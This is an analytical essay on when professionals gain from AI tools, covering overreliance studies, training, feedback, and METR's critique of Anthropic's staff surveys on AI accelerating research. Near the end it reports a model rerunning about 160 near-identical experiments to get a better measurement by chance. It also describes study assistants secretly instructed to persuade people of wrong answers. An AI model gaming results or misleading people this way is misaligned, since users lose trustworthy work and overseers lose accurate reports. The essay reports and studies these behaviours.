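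If AI improves so that it helps with eight of the ten tasks, the time it can save (G) rises to 160 minutes and the time it can waste (L) falls to 90. The worker then gains from having the tool if she chooses correctly more than 36% of the time, down from 60%. She would gain even by tossing a coin. But using AI every time now saves 70 minutes, and she has to choose correctly more than 64% of the time to save more than that. With good enough AI, the argument against letting her choose is that she loses more time by skipping it where it would help than she saves by skipping it where it would hurt, and no longer that she uses it too much.

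Rare errors that take a long time to fix can outweigh the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on each of 99 tasks, but on the hundredth makes a mistake that takes 50 hours to fix. A professional who always uses AI makes the right choice 99% of the time and still loses 17 hours overall. If she uses it on all the suitable tasks, she has to recognise the unsuitable one more than 34% of the time to save time overall. She gets little practice at this because such tasks are rare, and if the mistake affects a client or patient, she may never hear about it.

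### Leaving the choice to professionals

The main argument for letting professionals decide is that they know things about a task that nobody could write into a rule. The same tool also affects people differently. Lobentanzer cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their work sometimes fell. Individual agents also gained more on unusual problems than on routine ones, so a rule based on the average would suit few of them.

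Expertise also seems to offer limited protection against bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public. But the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its suggestion in writing without highlighting the relevant text. People who saw no suggestions made fewer mistakes on these questions than people who saw wrong ones.

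So far, there is little evidence to support letting professionals decide on the grounds that they will learn when AI helps. METR's first trial showed no clear learning effect, and in the laboratory, people who had just used AI became more eager to use it again on tasks where it was slower.

Using AI might even erode the knowledge professionals need to decide when to use it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and skills, describes doctors who began routinely using AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate in procedures without AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review cautions that the study was observational, so something else could have caused the fall, and that the AI was not a generative model. If the effect is real, a professional's judgement of when she can do without AI will become less accurate as her unaided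 skills decline.

### Letting organisations test tasks and set rules

An organisation can run comparisons that no individual could, and then tell staff which kinds of work to give to AI. Its rules can be imperfect and still help. Suppose the ten tasks fall into two types, one containing five of the six suitable tasks and one unsuitable task, and the other containing the remaining four. Using AI only for the first type saves 55 minutes. A worker choosing for herself would have to be right more than 78% of the time to save more.

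Organisations can also take account of effects that workers can't see from one task. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. A junior lawyer who judged AI by her assisted drafts would have had no reason to notice this, but her firm might want her to write some drafts without AI.

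Lobentanzer argues for this kind of planning. He wants organisations to quantify the gains they expect before they adopt a tool, subtract the cost of human checking, specify which users and tasks should benefit, and later measure the results in the same units. His review makes a good case that expectations are often wrong, but it doesn't test whether organisations that plan this way make better decisions.

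Organisations have misjudged AI as well. Many American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63, and at the threshold used for alerts it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. This supports having organisations run their own tests, but also shows that an organisation with the authority to set rules hasn't necessarily run any tests.

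The more basic objection is that AI can help with one part of a task and hurt another. Banning AI for the brand case would have prevented the bad analysis, but also the help with writing. Finer rules could in principle solve this. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that advised people case by case on whether to use the AI's answer. On multiple-choice questions, people who had GPT-3.5 and this advice got 69.8% right, compared with 75.0% for those who had GPT-3.5 without it, and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but there was no sign that the advice helped.

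### Letting workers choose, with feedback

A compromise is to let workers decide but show them how their choices turn out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had secretly instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one.

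| | Followed a reliable assistant | Followed an unreliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shown the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not shown it | 38% | 48% |

People didn't distinguish between an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong unless they got feedback, in which case they learned the difference within a few conversations. They mostly learned this by losing trust in the bad assistant, since they had trusted both highly from the start.

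It is much easier to learn that an assistant is always wrong than to learn which tasks it gets wrong. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues told some assistants that had been right four times in a row to argue for a wrong answer in the last conversation. These assistants still persuaded people more often than chance, even though the participants had received feedback every time. The feedback had taught people how far to trust the assistant in general, which reduces bias, but it hadn't taught them to spot its mistakes. The participants were also students answering puzzles, whereas professionals usually don't learn the right answer within minutes of making a decision.

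Workers could produce some of the missing feedback by copying Becker and colleagues' procedure. They would forecast how long each task will take, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI, and record how long it actually takes. No one seems to have tested whether this improves people's later choices about when to use AI.

Professionals who timed their own tasks with and without AI would quickly detect large effects but not small ones. If a developer's tasks varied as much as those in METR's first trial, she would need to time about a dozen to have an even chance of detecting that AI halved her time. To have the same chance of detecting a 19% slowdown, she would need about 200, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work. To find out whether AI's effect differed by that much between two kinds of task, she would need about 800, and by the time she finished them she would probably be using a different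 model.

A team could pool its results to reach an answer sooner, though it would learn more about its average member than about any one person. METR's second trial also showed that such records can be unreliable, because people may hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI or lose track of time when running several agents at once. A worker running the test for her own benefit could avoid part of the problem by tossing a coin only when she is unsure whether AI would help, since she doesn't need to test a job that AI can do in a tenth of the time.

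For work like the brand case, where the risk is a wrong answer rather than lost time, someone also has to check a sample of answers produced with and without AI against what turned out to be right.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Another remedy is to teach people about a model's weaknesses before they start. Some of the BCG consultants received a half-hour overview that included a warning about bad reasoning, but they did no better on the brand case than colleagues who hadn't received it. More specific training has worked at least once.

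Mozannar and colleagues asked people to judge whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. They used an algorithm to find groups of similar images where people had relied on the system too much or too little, had a language model describe each group, and taught participants the descriptions. Accuracy was 82.6% with this training and 77.2% without it. Trained participants also took about two seconds less per image.

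The same training made no difference on the questions with GPT-3.5, where people got 74.4% right with the training and 75.0% without it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations already helped people see when its answers were uncertain. Even on images, some of the improvement may have come from practice. People whose training used a rival method for finding the system's weak spots got 80.4% right, which was not clearly different from either group.

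Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may realise that she shouldn't trust GPT-3.5 on a question but still not know the answer. Using the same questions and descriptions, they asked 20 people before and after training whether they would use AI for each question. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail.

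The improvement was uneven. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people were applying the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The participants were mostly doctoral students and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the questions again. Still, the study directly measures how well people can tell when AI will fail and when it won't, which most of the field experiments don't.

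Any such training soon goes out of date. Stringham and colleagues also grouped school mathematics problems by the skill each requires and counted the skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes, while the more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5's five weak skills would have avoided using GPT-4o on several kinds of problem it could handle.

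Suppose a worker in the ten-task example has learned exactly which six tasks to give to AI. A new model then helps with two of the other four but fails on one of the six. If she keeps to her old list, she saves 55 minutes instead of a possible 140. Some of this loss comes from underuse and some from overreliance, and she cannot tell that her list is out of date unless someone tests the new model.

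As models improve, there may also be fewer patterns of failure to teach professionals. Nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's mistakes fell outside its one weak skill, scattered across problems it usually got right. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, but a warning about a kind of task where AI succeeds 95% of the time is hard to act on. The list would at least be easy to update. Stringham and colleagues found that showing GPT-4o a model's wrong answers and asking what they had in common produced fairly accurate descriptions, though this requires a set of questions with known answers.

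### Slowing people down

Designers can change how AI's answers are presented instead of teaching people when to distrust them. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites evidence that making people stop and think before they see or accept a recommendation reduces overreliance, although people like such systems less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same overreliance.

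These methods take time, which matters if the purpose of using AI was to save it. Adding a five-minute check to each of the ten tasks would take 50 minutes. Each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth three minutes in that example, so the check would have to raise accuracy by nearly 17 points to make up for the time it takes. The check could easily be worthwhile on a task like the brand case, where a mistake costs the client far more than the consultant's time.

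### Staff surveys and the speed of AI research

If professionals misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work, surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence of how much it speeds up AI research. METR draws this conclusion, and Becker and colleagues say their results show why field experiments are needed as well as developer surveys and expert forecasts. The size of this speedup matters because AI that greatly accelerates AI research could help build its own successors, and progress might then become too fast to manage safely.

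METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's use of such a survey. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had passed most of the company's automated tests, so the tests could no longer show that it was unable to automate research. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

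METR thinks the answers provide little evidence, partly because its own developer trials made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It also criticises the survey. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, which doesn't distinguish a remote possibility from a nearly even one. The wording suggested that Anthropic hoped to rule the ability out. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave higher answers. Four then said the chance was below 50%, and one never answered directly.

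One could argue that METR's trials make the survey more reassuring, because if people who tend to overrate AI still don't think it can replace a junior colleague, it probably can't. But overestimating the time saved on a familiar task is different from misjudging what a model could do with better tools, and pressure to give a low answer would lead people to underrate AI. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. It recommends a larger survey with neutral wording and more finely graded answers, alongside measures such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

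Anthropic staff give widely varying estimates of how much more productive AI makes them. For Opus 4.6, the estimates ranged from 30% to 700% and averaged 152%, according to a comment on LessWrong's copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Only 16 people answered, so a single answer of 700% contributes 44 points to that average. For the earlier Opus 4.5, staff who used it heavily reported a median of twice the productivity and an average of more than three times. *Wunan's Shortform* quotes the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspects that those numbers are inflated but points out that Anthropic offered little other evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

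The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in 2026 to describe the model's abilities and risks, reports a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

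Besides the survey, the card reports automated research tasks on which the model beat the best human results, so these tasks can't rule anything out. It also describes failures in everyday use. In one, a user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after twice asking it to check the facts. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of the same code, to get a better measurement by chance. The card says that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend would predict, but attributes this to causes other than AI doing research. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the judgement of the official responsible for its safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders.

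The card also separates individual productivity from the pace of progress. Anthropic expects that doubling the rate at which AI improves would take far more than doubling each person's output. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast. She may well say that AI has quadrupled her speed, but she finishes the whole job only about 1.4 times as fast, and she still has to wait for computers to run her experiments.

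Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers two readings of the fourfold gain in the Mythos card. The figure could mean that Anthropic benefits as much as it would if all its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they work now. In that case, the post's author would expect powerful AI to arrive much sooner. If employees were instead thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most, the figure would imply a far smaller overall gain.

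Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 compares the model with the company's own engineers, checks whether its abilities are improving at the expected rate, and cites external testing by METR. These checks guard against wishful thinking better than a survey alone, but none of them measures how much AI speeds up research. METR still thinks carefully chosen survey questions could be informative when combined with records of how people spend their time.
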